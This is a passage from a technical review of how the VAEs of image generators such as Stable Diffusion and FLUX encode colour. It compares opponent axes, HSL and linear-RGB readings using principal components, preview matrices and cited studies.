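| Red | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Green | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Blue | 8 | 8 | 11 |

The principal components are the sets of weights that this matrix only multiplies by a constant, and that constant is the variance in that direction. The weights (1, 1, 1) become (27, 27, 27), because the first row adds up to 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 and the other two rows have the same sum. R + G + B is therefore a component with a variance of 27, or 87% of the total of 31. The weights (1, 1, −2) become (3, 3, −6), so R + G − 2B is a component with a variance of 3. It sets yellow, the mixture of red and green light, against blue. The weights (1, −1, 0) don't change, so R − G is the last component, with a variance of 1.

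The two colour axes are fixed here, unlike in the earlier example with equal correlations, because red and green vary together more closely than either does with blue. The axes change in a slightly different matrix where red and blue each have a variance of 11 and green has a variance of 10, with a covariance of 9 between green and each of the others and 8 between red and blue. The components are then R + G + B, R − B and R − 2G + B, with variances of 28, 3 and 1. The colour axes now run from orange to blue and from magenta to green.

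Both results are necessarily opponent. When all the covariances are positive, the weights of the first component all have the same sign. Any direction perpendicular to it must have weights of both signs, so it sets some of the signals against others. Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski (2002), in *Color opponency is an efficient representation of spectral properties in natural scenes*, list this as a shortcoming of principal component analysis, which leads "inevitably" to colour opponency. Finding opponent axes in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has learned a human colour space, and the colours at the ends of those axes matter much more.

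Real scenes give the axes that Buchsbaum and Gottschalk had derived from models. Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, recorded 12 scenes full of foliage near Baltimore and Brisbane, each in 43 narrow bands of wavelength. For 196,608 pixels they calculated how strongly each type of cone would respond in daylight, and they analysed the logarithms of these responses. With L, M and S for the logarithmic signals of the long-, medium- and short-wave cones, the components were almost exactly

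L + M + S

L + M − 2S

L − M

The data's spread along these axes is in the ratio 47 : 9.8 : 1. Brightness accounts for about 96% of the variance and the red–green difference for only 0.04%.

They then analysed patches of 3 × 3 pixels, in which a component could have combined colours from different pixels in any way. Nearly every component was a spatial pattern in just one of the same three colour directions. A VAE's code also covers a block of pixels, so this analysis is a closer comparison than the single-pixel one.

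It is less clear how much of this is due to natural scenes. When Ruderman and colleagues replaced the measured spectra with random ones, whose wavelengths fluctuated independently, the axes were similar, although brightness no longer dominated. The overlap between the cones' sensitivities is therefore enough to produce these axes. Lee and colleagues kept natural scenes but replaced the cones with hypothetical sensors whose sensitivities did not overlap. Opponent axes appeared again, and the signals of the long- and medium-wave sensors still had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for human cones. This second test is more relevant to a neural network, which receives red, green and blue values rather than cone signals.

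Lee and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals and lets the axes meet at any angle. Their colour axes were tilted relative to the cone-opponent ones, and several ran between blue and orange. These axes gave a shorter code than principal components, at 1.83 bits against 4.46. Efficiency therefore favours opponent axes in general but does not specifically favour perpendicular ones. The axes that Ruderman and colleagues found depend on the logarithmic scale. They see no compelling reason to insist on right angles, and they do not offer the result as a prediction of what neurons do.

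### Uniform colours in Stable Diffusion

In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) looked for these axes in a VAE with four latent channels. They made uniform-colour images from a grid of 12 hues, 6 saturations and 5 intensities in HSV. (The paper gives the total as 300, but 12 × 6 × 5 is 360.) They used the same averaging and principal component analysis as the FLUX study. The third column below gives each channel's share of a component, calculated by squaring the published weights.

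| Component | Share of variance | Main channels | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6% | channel 2 (65%), channel 1 (33%) | dark to light |
| 2 | 31.7% | channel 3 (58%), channel 4 (32%) | green to magenta |
| 3 | 13.5% | channel 4 (65%), channel 3 (35%) | blue to orange |
| 4 | 0.2% | channel 1 (65%), channel 2 (27%) | none visible |

As in FLUX, three dimensions hold nearly everything, and the hues form a ring in the plane of the second and third components. Arias and colleagues confirmed the colours by encoding a colour wheel and decoding each of these two components alone. The second gave magentas and greens, and the third gave blues and oranges. The paper's list of contributions calls the magenta–green axis cyan–magenta, which must be a slip or a loose name, since cyan and magenta are only 120° apart in HSL, whereas green and magenta are opposites.

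The first component matches brightness only moderately. Its correlation with the mean of the red, green and blue values is 0.72, so the mean accounts for about half of its variance. The component does not seem to follow luminance, which gives green more weight, because on an evenly spaced grid of this kind a luminance-weighted sum of the stored values would have a correlation of over 0.9 with the plain mean. The first component therefore seems to contain some colour as well.

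Arias and colleagues compared the angle in the plane with the HSV hue and found a circular correlation (a correlation for angles) of −0.69. The negative sign means only that the ring runs in the opposite direction. The correlation is well short of a perfect match, but part of the shortfall may have nothing to do with the network, because the sample included greys, which have no hue.

The unequal shares of the second and third components, 31.7% and 13.5%, are more interesting than the paper suggests. If the encoder had arranged the hues in a perfect circle around grey, the two shares would have been equal and the axes would have been more or less arbitrary. The actual shares correspond to a ring about one and a half times as long from green to magenta as from blue to orange. The encoder must have introduced this stretch, because a grid of evenly spaced hues treats red, green and blue alike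 and has no preferred colour axis. The stretch gives the opponent reading a reason to prefer one pair of axes in the plane over all others, which the description by hue and saturation lacks.

The evidence that single channels serve as the colour axes (sense 1) is poor. Arias and colleagues associate green–magenta with channel 3 and blue–orange with channel 4, but by the weights they report, each axis is a substantial mixture of both channels. Within the plane of channels 3 and 4, the colour axes are rotated by about 37° from the channels, where 45° is the maximum possible misalignment. The axes are still straight directions (sense 2). A separate experiment with grey shapes also found that channel 4 carries a good deal of information about shape.

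### Natural images in five VAEs

Uniform colours are an unusual input, and a single VAE might be an exception. Santamaria and colleagues therefore used natural images and tested the VAEs of SD1.5, SDXL, SD3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. They also trained smaller autoencoders on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 pixel photographs. These were VAEs, plain autoencoders without noise or regularisation, and VQ-VAEs, which pick each code from a learned list.

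Their simplest experiment encodes a picture, adds a constant δ to one latent channel at every position, and decodes the result. In every autoencoder they tried, the picture's colour shifted in a consistent direction, and the shift, measured in ΔE00, grew steadily with δ. Small offsets left the content intact, while larger ones began to disturb edges and textures. The experiment uses no trained probe, so it shows directly that the decoder takes colour from these channels.

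In an autoencoder with only three latent channels, the channels closely match the opponent scheme, with one controlling brightness and the other two controlling the colour axes. In autoencoders with more channels, a typical channel instead shifts the picture along a mixture of the axes, and two channels may both turn it green. Sense 1 therefore holds for the small three-channel models but not for the VAEs of current generators.

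To recover the axes for those VAEs, Santamaria and colleagues take seven reference objects, shift one channel at a time, measure the changes in L*, a* and b*, and find the principal directions of these changes. They get one luminance direction and two opponent ones, which they later use to control colour in a method called ColorTuning. But the choice of CIELAB partly determines this result. Once the strongest direction is close to L*, the other two must lie close to the a*b* plane, where every straight line through grey runs between contrasting colours. The procedure could not have found a hue angle even if the network had one.

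They also analyse the encoder, by replacing it with a matrix. One million patches of 16 × 16 pixels go through the encoder, and a least-squares fit finds the matrix M that best turns the patches into their codes:

M = Z X⁺

Here the columns of X are the patches, measured as deviations from mid-grey, the columns of Z are their codes, and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. A singular value decomposition, M = U Σ Vᵀ, splits the matrix into input patterns (the columns of V), gains (the diagonal of Σ) and the code each pattern produces (the columns of U). The encoder is most sensitive to the patterns with the largest gains.

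In all five VAEs, the leading patterns were either achromatic or opponent, and their colours fell along two main directions on the chromaticity diagram. This alignment is more informative than the contrast between opponent colours, because reversing the sign of any pattern that deviates from grey produces its complement. A pattern could have combined purple in one corner with orange in another, as could a component in the foliage scenes, but the leading patterns mostly did not. Another advantage over principal components is that a matrix describes the encoder's response to any input. If the encoder is close to linear, the result depends little on the choice of test images.

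The argument then depends on whether the encoder is close to linear. Santamaria and colleagues checked this by comparing the full network's output with the output of versions where a matrix replaces the encoder, the decoder or both. On average, the linear version accounts for about 65% of the response, but this varies widely between comparisons. In the table, 1 means a perfect approximation and 0 means an error as large as the response itself.

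| VAE | Matrix for encoder, 16 × 16 | Matrix for encoder, 64 × 64 | Matrices for both, 16 × 16 | Matrices for both, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| SDXL | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| SD3 | −0.03 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The second column is the most relevant, because the main analysis replaces the encoder and uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels. For SD3 the approximation explains nothing there, and for SDXL it explains very little. The cause is probably the small patch size. A picture of 16 × 16 pixels is encoded as only 2 × 2 positions, all at the border, and the VAEs themselves reconstruct it poorly. SD3's reconstruction error is 37% of the original's energy at this size, and 5% at 64 × 64.

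The larger size is therefore the better test. With 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, Santamaria and colleagues found qualitatively similar patterns, and the encoder matrix explained 58% to 74% of the response. They first reduced the colours for these plots with a standard algorithm, which makes the directions look cleaner. The evidence for opponent patterns is reasonably good for the two FLUX models at either size, but for the three Stable Diffusion models it comes from the larger images.

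### Which opponent axes?

"Opponent" can refer to several human systems, and an older set of axes has nothing to do with vision. Ohta, Kanade and Sakai (1980), in *Color Information for Region Segmentation*, wanted to divide photographs into regions by colour. They ran principal component analyses on the red, green and blue values of region after region in eight pictures, and settled on three sums that worked well throughout:

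(R + G + B) / 3

R − B

(2G − R − B) / 2

These are the components of the second covariance example above, apart from scale and sign. One colour axis runs from orange to blue and the other from green to magenta, the same pairs that Arias and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion.

Expressing the ends of an axis as HSL hue angles makes the systems easier to compare. The values below are for small steps away from mid-grey and come from the standard conversion formulas.

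| System | Axis nearest to red–green | Axis nearest to blue–yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Cone-opponent | 345° and 165° | 257° and 77° |
| CIELAB | 345° and 165° | 219° and 39° |
| Ohta and colleagues | 300° and 120° | 210° and 30° |

Stable Diffusion's green–magenta axis is 45° away from both human versions of a red–green axis. Its blue–orange axis is only about 9° from CIELAB's b* axis, but nearly 50° from the cone-opponent one, whose ends *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants' visual preferences* labels chartreuse and violet. Both of Stable Diffusion's axes run diagonally to the cone-opponent axes. Going from blue to orange raises the long-wave signal relative to the medium-wave one and lowers the short-wave signal, while going from green to magenta raises both the relative long-wave signal and the short-wave signal. Colour names are coarse, so "blue" or "orange" could easily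 be 20° off these values, but a 45° difference is harder to explain that way.

Hering's pairs are not in the table because no formula defines them. People differ in which red looks neither yellowish nor bluish, so Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, determined red, yellow, green and blue hues separately for each of their ten participants. In a brain scanner, the participants rated how much redness, greenness, yellowness or blueness a coloured spiral contained. Activity in and around hV4, a colour-selective area of the visual cortex, reflected how similar the hues were, whatever the task. Patterns resembling Hering's scheme appeared only in frontal and parietal areas, and depended on the question asked. The study was small and presented as a poster, but it fits a wider dispute. Behavioural data support Hering's pairs,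 yet according to Ambati and colleagues nobody has found hard-wired processes in the cortex that correspond to them, and some vision scientists now reject the theory. Even if someone found an axis between pure red and pure green in a network, it would therefore not make the network resemble the visual cortex.

Santamaria and colleagues plot their two directions on a chromaticity diagram instead of naming the colours at the ends, and they report no angles between these directions and any human axis. Their evidence supports opponency across five VAEs but cannot be used to choose between the rows of the table. They also describe the axes as nonlinear, because the same displacement in the latent space changes an object's colour by different amounts depending on where it starts. But they measure the change in CIELAB, which is a nonlinear transformation of RGB, so even a latent space that encoded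 RGB linearly would show this effect.

The best available comparison thus favours axes derived from RGB statistics over those of the eye. This supports the efficient-coding argument that networks remove correlation from their inputs, but weakens the case that doing so gives them human colour axes. A network that decorrelates RGB values should arrive at the axes of those values, and Stable Diffusion's VAE appears to do so. Those axes resemble human ones only in their general layout, because the eye starts from different signals. But R − B and 2G − R − B are weighted sums of the stored RGB values, so finding these axes does not rule out that the VAE holds only a stretched copy of RGB.

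The VAE may do more than copy the colour statistics of photographs. Ohta and colleagues found R − B to be the more important of the two colour axes, but in the VAE's code for evenly sampled colours, green–magenta has more than twice the variance of the other axis. The encoder may amplify the direction in which photographs vary less, which the regularisation term encourages by pulling every channel towards the same variance. This is an inference from eight old pictures and one VAE, and nobody appears to have tested it.

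### Why an autoencoder would settle on particular axes

Compression does not require a network to line up its channels with meaningful axes. Rotating the whole latent space and building the opposite rotation into the decoder leaves the decoded pictures unchanged. The regularisation term's target, a bell curve, is the same in every direction, so it does not favour any rotation either. Santamaria and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

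A VAE does contain one such assumption, which Rolinek and colleagues identified in the same year: the separate noise in each channel. A simplified version of their argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that the decoder is roughly linear around some code, and let w_i be the change in the picture for each unit of channel i. Noise with spread σ_i in that channel adds σ_i²|w_i|² to the reconstruction error, while the regularisation term charges about −β log σ_i for keeping the noise small. The total is smallest when

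σ_i² = β / (2|w_i|²)

and the remaining cost of the channel, apart from a constant, is β log|w_i|. Adding up the channels gives β times the logarithm of the product of all the lengths |w_i|. Rotating the latent space changes this product, and it is smallest when the w_i are perpendicular to each other.

For example, suppose brightness changes the picture by 3 units and some colour contrast changes it by 1 unit, in perpendicular directions. If each has its own channel, the product of their lengths is 3 × 1 = 3. After a rotation of 45°, both channels affect brightness and colour, each has a length of √5, and the product is 5. The rotated code's loss is therefore higher than the aligned code's by β log(5/3), or about half of β. Training therefore pushes each channel towards one principal direction of the data, which for colour means brightness or an opponent axis. Zietlow and colleagues later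 added that this result is meaningful only if the directions of greatest variance in the data coincide with the data's real factors.

When β is around a millionth, the aligned code has only a tiny advantage, which is consistent with the observation that the channels of image generators mix the colour axes. The three-channel VAE also fits, since it stores little besides colour and coarse structure.

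The three-channel plain autoencoder has no noise or regularisation term, so every rotation of its latent space gives the same loss, yet its channels also line up with brightness and two opponent axes. Santamaria and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not predict this, and point out that opponent directions had already appeared in earlier plain autoencoders. However, finding opponent directions somewhere in a latent space is less surprising than finding them in single channels, and only the second finding needs a special explanation.

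The channels may align with brightness and opponent colours by chance. If one of three channels happens to carry brightness, the other two must carry most of the colour, and any two pairs of contrasting colours would pass as opponent axes. Only one channel then has to align by chance, and for a random rotation in three dimensions, the probability that some channel lies within 20° of the brightness axis is about 18%. The alignment may instead come from the training algorithm, Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and so does not treat all rotations alike. Both explanations are conjectures. Training the same autoencoder from many random starts would test the first, and switching to plain gradient descent would test the second.

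Explanations other than efficient coding could also account for the axes themselves. Developers train all these VAEs on similar photographs, in the same file formats and with similar penalties, so agreement among five of them does not show what causes the axes. No published experiment appears to distinguish between the following possibilities, and the assessments of them here are inferences.

The sRGB curve is the least likely explanation. Ruderman and colleagues found nearly the same axes whether they analysed the cone signals directly or took their logarithms first, and taking logarithms bends the scale far more than sRGB does. The choice of primaries probably matters more, because it determines which of the three values vary together. In the covariance examples, small differences in how the values vary together were enough to turn one set of axes into the other.

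JPEG compression is a more serious candidate. Most photographs on the web are JPEG files. The format converts RGB into a brightness value and two colour differences, and usually stores the colour differences at lower resolution. Brightness therefore has finer detail than colour in these files, and an encoder trained on them may well learn to treat the two differently. But one of JPEG's colour axes runs between hues of about 250° and 70°, and the other between about 340° and 160°. Both are about 40° from the blue–orange and green–magenta axes in Stable Diffusion. JPEG could therefore have helped to separate brightness from colour without determining the colour axes.

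Perceptual losses such as LPIPS could have influenced both. Santamaria and colleagues note that the first layers of image-classification networks, whose activations LPIPS uses, contain achromatic and colour-opponent units. The loss may therefore penalise errors along those units' axes more than others, and the VAE would then acquire its axes from the classifier. One could separate these causes by training otherwise identical VAEs on uncompressed photographs and on JPEG copies, with and without the perceptual loss, and then with the red, green and blue inputs replaced by other mixtures. If efficient coding is the right explanation, the opponent axes should appear with or without JPEG compression and the perceptual loss, and should shift predictably when the inputs are replaced.

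## The case that it is a nearly linear copy of RGB

HSL is a rearrangement of red, green and blue values, and the opponent axes found in Stable Diffusion are weighted sums of them. Both patterns would therefore appear if the encoder only applied an affine map to those values. Nobody appears to have defended this reading in print as a rival to the other two. Santamaria and colleagues come closest. They argue that a first-order approximation should work well for an encoder trained for reconstruction, but they use it to look for opponent patterns.

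### The cube on its corner

Suppose that the encoder gives a uniform colour with stored values R, G and B the code

z = k + R r + G g + B b

Here k is the code for black, and r, g and b are fixed vectors, each with one number per channel of the code. If these vectors are linearly independent, the codes fill a skewed box whose eight corners are the codes for the corners of the RGB cube.

The greys have equal values of R, G and B, so their codes are k + R(r + g + b), a straight line from black to white. When the box is viewed along this line, r + g + b projects to zero. Red is then at r, yellow at r + g = −b, green at g, cyan at −r, blue at b and magenta at −g. The six pure hues therefore surround the grey line in the right order (or the reverse order, if the map mirrors the cube), with complementary colours on opposite sides. The box also narrows towards black and white, like a cube standing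 on its corner, so its outline resembles a bicone.

An opponent space made of weighted sums, such as R − B and 2G − R − B, is another affine image of the RGB cube. Finding a ring of hues and three principal components therefore cannot show whether a generator has learned HSL, RGB or a linear opponent space.

A linear copy of RGB would have variance in only three components. The other readings allow an encoder to arrange colours by hue, or by opponent contrasts, on a curved surface that extends through all its channels. Pach and colleagues found that three components explain 100% of the variance in FLUX.1, and the ICML version of their paper reports the same for the VAEs of SD3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. In Stable Diffusion, the fourth component accounts for only 0.2%. These results are consistent with a linear copy but do not prove one, because an encoder that computed CIELAB coordinates and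 stored them in three straight directions would also have exactly three components, even though CIELAB is not a linear function of RGB.

### How high are yellow and blue?

The eight anchors of the HSL mapping are the corners of the cube, so their positions offer a way to test the readings. The obvious measure is height along the grey line, with black at 0 and white at 1. HSL puts pure yellow and pure blue at 0.5. An unstretched RGB cube puts them at 0.67 and 0.33, the means of their three values. CIELAB lightness gives 0.97 and 0.32. (These figures use the screen's own white as reference, so they differ slightly from the W3C values given earlier.)

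Yellow and blue alone can mislead, however. Suppose that the encoder copies RGB but stretches blue by a factor of √2, so that the code is (R, G, √2 B). The grey line then has the direction (1, 1, √2), and a perpendicular dropped onto it from any colour lands at the height

(R + G + 2B) / 4

This code contains only scaled RGB values, yet it puts yellow and blue at 0.5, as HSL does. It differs from HSL on red and green, which it puts at 0.25 rather than 0.5.

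The average position of red, green and blue gives a more reliable test. In the linear formula above, this average is k + (r + g + b)/3, a third of the way up the grey line, and stretching or skewing the space doesn't change that. The average of yellow, cyan and magenta is two thirds of the way up, so the ring of hues zigzags between two levels. In an HSL bicone, the ring is flat and both averages are halfway up.

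| Measure of height | Red | Green | Blue | Average of the three | Yellow | Grey with stored value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL lightness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean of stored RGB | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Amount of light (luminance) | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| CIELAB lightness | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

The last column is there to show whether an encoder copies stored values or amounts of light. The three primaries cannot distinguish the two because the sRGB curve leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, but the two kinds of copy differ on greys between 0 and 1.

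The anchors also allow a check that doesn't involve heights. Black, red, green and blue determine an affine map, which then predicts the other four corners. Yellow, for example, should be at red + green − black. If the measured anchors are far from these predictions, the encoder is not close to affine.

The measured positions of the anchors do not seem to have been published. Pach and colleagues released a script for computing them, but neither the code's documentation nor the paper lists the coordinates. Anyone with the FLUX.1 encoder could obtain them by encoding eight plain images.

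### Previews from a small matrix

Programmers found practical evidence for a nearly linear code before these studies appeared. They wanted to show users a picture while it was still forming, but running the full decoder at every step took too long. In *Decoding latents to RGB without upscaling*, a discussion on the Hugging Face forum, a user named keturn presented a 4 × 3 matrix for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that turns the four channels at each position into one RGB pixel. Keturn fitted the matrix to greyscale images, bright saturated colours and mid-tones. It was over two thousand times faster than the decoder, and keturn described the result as "a little undersaturated".

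A similar matrix for Stable Diffusion 1.5 appears in *latent_formats.py*, a file from the image-generation program Fooocus:

| Latent channel | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3512 | 0.2297 | 0.3227 |
| 2 | 0.3250 | 0.4974 | 0.2350 |
| 3 | −0.2829 | 0.1762 | 0.2721 |
| 4 | −0.2120 | −0.2616 | −0.7177 |

A pixel's red value is the sum of the channels, each multiplied by its number in the "Red" column. The green and blue values work the same way.

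This matrix can be compared with the principal components that Arias and colleagues found for uniform colours. Each component is a fixed weighted sum of the four channels, so the matrix can be used to predict how a one-unit step along it changes the picture. Assuming that both sets of numbers describe the same VAE, the predictions are as follows.

| Component | Change in red | Change in green | Change in blue | Visible effect |
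|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.37 | lighter, slightly yellow |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.19 | towards magenta-pink (hue 318°) |
| 3 | −0.03 | −0.34 | −0.76 | darker, towards orange (hue 34°) |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.08 | −0.08 | very little |

The signs of the components are arbitrary, so moving the other way along the second gives green, and along the third, blue. Arias and colleagues saw the same colours when they decoded the components with the full network, and they also saw nothing in the fourth. The matrix for version 1.4 gives a similar result, with hues of 339° and 25° and little effect from the fourth component. A rough matrix fitted by hand to a few pictures therefore gives nearly the same three colour dimensions as an analysis of uniform colours. This is good evidence that colour in this VAE varies along straight directions (sense 2).

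The calculation also weakens the earlier conclusion, based only on colour names, that Stable Diffusion's green–magenta axis is closer to the axis from RGB statistics (300°) than to the human red–green axes (345°). One matrix puts it at 318°, which is 27° from the human axes, and the other at 339°, which is 6° from them. These estimates differ too much for the colours at the ends of the axis to show whether it fits RGB statistics or human vision better.

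For SDXL, TimothyAlexisVass (2024), in *Explaining the SDXL latent space*, published a matrix with constant offsets, which makes it a full affine map. With z₁ to z₄ for the four channels and output on the usual scale from 0 to 255, it is

R = 150 + 60 z₁ − 60 z₂ + 25 z₃ − 70 z₄

G = 140 + 60 z₁ − 5 z₂ + 15 z₃ − 50 z₄

B = 130 + 60 z₁ + 10 z₂ − 5 z₃ − 35 z₄

TimothyAlexisVass describes the channels as luminance, cyan against red, lime against purple, and pattern or structure. The numbers only partly fit this description. The fourth channel changes brightness almost as much as the first, and the third runs towards a yellowish orange with a hue of 40°, whereas lime is at 90°. The SDXL matrix in the Fooocus file gives the third channel a hue of 87°, which is close to lime, so the two matrices differ by nearly 50° on that channel.

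None of these sources measures the error of its matrix. They compare the previews with the decoder's output by eye, or not at all, and a preview can be useful even when its colours are visibly wrong. One participant in the forum discussion suggested improving the fit by adding a constant term, then quadratic and cubic terms. Comparing these fits would also show how far the code departs from linearity, because if it is nearly linear, a quadratic fit should be only slightly more accurate than an affine one. The discussion links to versions with a constant term and with a small neural network, but does not compare their accuracy.

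The Fooocus file has no matrix for FLUX, the model for which Pach and colleagues proposed the HSL interpretation. The closest evidence is the linear approximation on natural images, with figures of around 70% for the two FLUX encoders at the larger image size. Those figures cover edges and texture as well as colour, so the fit for uniform colours could be considerably better.

### How the choice of method can produce axes

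Principal components depend on the colours in the sample. If an encoder copied RGB values unchanged, it would have no preferred colour axes of its own, so the sample alone would determine its components. The shares of variance below follow from the formulas for RGB and HSV, and the last row repeats the earlier example of strongly correlated values.

| Colours encoded | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
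|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the RGB cube | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Spread evenly over HSV | 73% | 14% | 14% |
| RGB values with correlations of 0.9 | 93% | 3% | 3% |

When colours are sampled evenly over RGB, the variance is the same in every direction, so the principal components could point anywhere. Sampling evenly in HSV with the same encoder makes the grey line the first component, because HSV multiplies all three RGB values by the same brightness factor, so they rise and fall together. Pach and colleagues and Arias and colleagues both sampled HSV, so a dominant brightness axis in their results is not by itself a finding about the network.

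Santamaria and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing a matrix fitted to the encoder, but their singular vectors depend on another choice, which is how to measure the size of an input. The leading singular vector is the input pattern that produces the largest response for its size. They measure size by summing the squares of the pixel values, so red, green and blue count equally.

By the ordinary measure, an encoder that copies a colour's RGB values unchanged has a gain of 1 in every colour direction, so none stands out. If a difference in blue instead counts only half as much as the same difference in red or green, perhaps because people notice it less, a pure blue change produces twice the response for its size. Blue then becomes the leading direction, even though the encoder has not changed. Neither measure is wrong, but the claim that an encoder is "most sensitive" to certain colours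 is incomplete unless it specifies how colour differences are measured.

The published plots order the singular vectors by how much colour they contain, and the chromaticity diagrams use those that combine large gains with high colour variance. This is a sensible way to look for colour axes, but a vector's place near the front of the plots is weak evidence that the encoder responds strongly to it.

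### What a linear copy would still have to explain

Supporters of the other readings can reply that a nearly linear encoder would itself be a finding, because these encoders have many nonlinear layers and their training does not require a linear code. For example, an encoder could store the cube of each RGB value and the decoder could take the cube root, with perfect reconstruction. The argument that a VAE stays close to the identity applies to the encoder and decoder together, so it does not explain why the encoder alone should be nearly linear. Noise in the latent channels may be part of the explanation. If the noise is about equally strong everywhere, colours that the encoder crowds together are harder for the decoder to tell apart. Training would then favour an encoder that evenly spaces whatever steps the reconstruction penalty treats as equal, though this is only a conjecture.

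The results on natural images also do not depend on uniform colours. The leading patterns mostly keep to two colour directions even when colour varies across the patch, which the argument from the cube cannot predict because it concerns single colours. But these results cannot be evidence against a linear copy either, because this analysis replaces the encoder with a matrix, so every pattern it finds must be a weighted sum of red, green and blue pixel values.

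The best reply is that even an affine encoder can change the shape of the RGB cube, and with it the relative distances between colours. Six numbers determine every distance: the lengths of the vectors r, g and b and the three angles between them. In an unaltered copy of RGB, the lengths are equal and the angles are right angles. Any departure from this comes from the encoder and may reflect the statistics of photographs, the training penalties or human judgements that entered through them.

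Stable Diffusion's VAE does differ from an unaltered copy of RGB. On a grid like the one Arias and colleagues used, the first component of such a copy would account for between about two thirds and three quarters of the variance, depending on how the saturation and intensity levels are spaced, and the other two components would share the rest equally. The measured shares are 55%, 32% and 13%. The encoder has therefore stretched one colour axis more than the other and given colour a larger share of the variance relative to brightness.

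The opponent reading can be restated as a more specific version of the linear reading, in which the code is nearly linear and the encoder stretches the RGB cube along a brightness axis and two opponent axes. HSL cannot be restated this way, because its lightness depends on which of the three RGB values are the largest and smallest, and stretching the cube cannot put the pure hues in a flat ring.

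### HSL against plain interpolation

The HSL mapping has to outperform a mapping that uses the same anchors without HSL. The obvious candidate is trilinear interpolation in RGB, which places every colour at a weighted average of the eight corner anchors. Each corner's weight is the product of three factors, one for each primary. If the primary is fully on at that corner, the factor is the colour's stored value for that primary; if it is off, the factor is 1 minus that value. Orange (1, 0.5, 0) is therefore halfway between the red and yellow anchors, and light red (1, 0.5, 0.5) is the average of the red, yellow, magenta and white anchors. Both mappings use the same 24 numbers. If the encoder is affine, the interpolation is exact for every colour.

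The ICML version of the paper makes the comparison closer, because it replaces the formula discussed earlier for placing a colour. The new one starts at the grey of the desired lightness, c_L, and adds a displacement:

c = c_L + s (1 − |2l − 1|) R_h d

Here d is the direction of the hue from the centre of the hue ring, and R_h is the ring's radius for that hue (a length, not the red value). Between two anchors, the direction follows an arc instead of a straight edge. This removes the old formula's main flaw, its error in the lightness of light and dark colours. The average error in reading finished walls has fallen from a ΔE00 of 13 to 7. Saturation remains a problem. In the object-only version, the saturation error is 53% for light colours and 55% for dark ones, compared with 28% for bright ones, so the old formula was probably not the main cause of that gap.

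On an unstretched RGB cube, the new formula places the six anchor hues correctly at every saturation and lightness. Any success with those hues in FLUX therefore supports a linear copy of RGB as much as it supports HSL. Between the anchors, the arc bulges outwards, so orange ends up at (1.11, 0.5, −0.11), about 22% too far from grey and outside the range of possible colours. Half of the twelve hues in the PRECISE test are midway between two anchors, where the bulge is greatest.

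Reading a colour from a code still depends on a flat ring. On the same cube, the new formulas give pure yellow a lightness of 67% and a saturation of 141%. These errors would be useful in a comparison, because plain interpolation would not produce them.

A fair test would compare each mapping's predictions with the true codes for colours that were not used to fit either mapping. Setting each primary to 0, 0.5 or 1 and leaving out the eight corners gives 19 such colours. If FLUX has a flat ring of hues and a bicone around it, light red should be at a height of 0.75, whereas interpolation from the corners would put it at 0.625. In that case, HSL would be clearly more accurate. If interpolation is nearly exact, the HSL formulas add nothing to a description of the code as a copy of RGB. If both mappings fail in the same places, the code is probably curved, and CIELAB would be worth testing next.

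Pach and colleagues report no plain-RGB baseline, and nobody else appears to have published this comparison.

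## Whether distances in learned colour spaces match the differences people see

An affine encoder cannot reproduce human colour differences exactly, because a given change in RGB moves the code by the same distance whatever the starting colour. Raising the red value of mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), to 0.6 makes an obvious difference, with a ΔE00 of about 11.5. Raising the red value of pure green, (0, 1, 0), to 0.1 gives a ΔE00 of only about 0.2, which nobody will notice. Both changes add 0.1 to the red value, so they have the same length in the code, however the encoder stretches the RGB cube.

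Distances in a network's colour space can match the differences people see (sense 4) locally or globally. They match locally if the smallest colour differences people can see correspond to steps of the same length everywhere in the space. They match globally if colours that people find similar lie close together and colours they find different lie far apart. A space can match well globally but badly locally, because errors in the length of small steps may leave the order of the large distances mostly intact.

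Most of the evidence on both questions comes from networks that recognise images or process text, not from image generators.

### Just-visible steps

The main local study is the one by Ehab and colleagues, who compared about 50 image encoders with human discrimination data. One of them was a Stable Diffusion VAE, the only part of an image generator in the set. (The text names the VAE of Stable Diffusion 3, but the appendix lists SDXL.)

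Ehab and colleagues used 18 reference colours and four levels of chroma, from 5 to 80, all at the same lightness. Around each reference colour, CIEDE2000 defines an ellipse of colours that people cannot tell apart from it. They drew a circle around this ellipse, with a radius equal to the ellipse's full length. They took 250 colours from inside the ellipse and 250 from the rest of the circle, and passed a uniform-colour image of each through the encoder.

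They then ranked the 500 colours by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between a colour's code and the reference colour's code. The 250 most similar colours formed the network's region. The score is the number of colours in both regions divided by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1.

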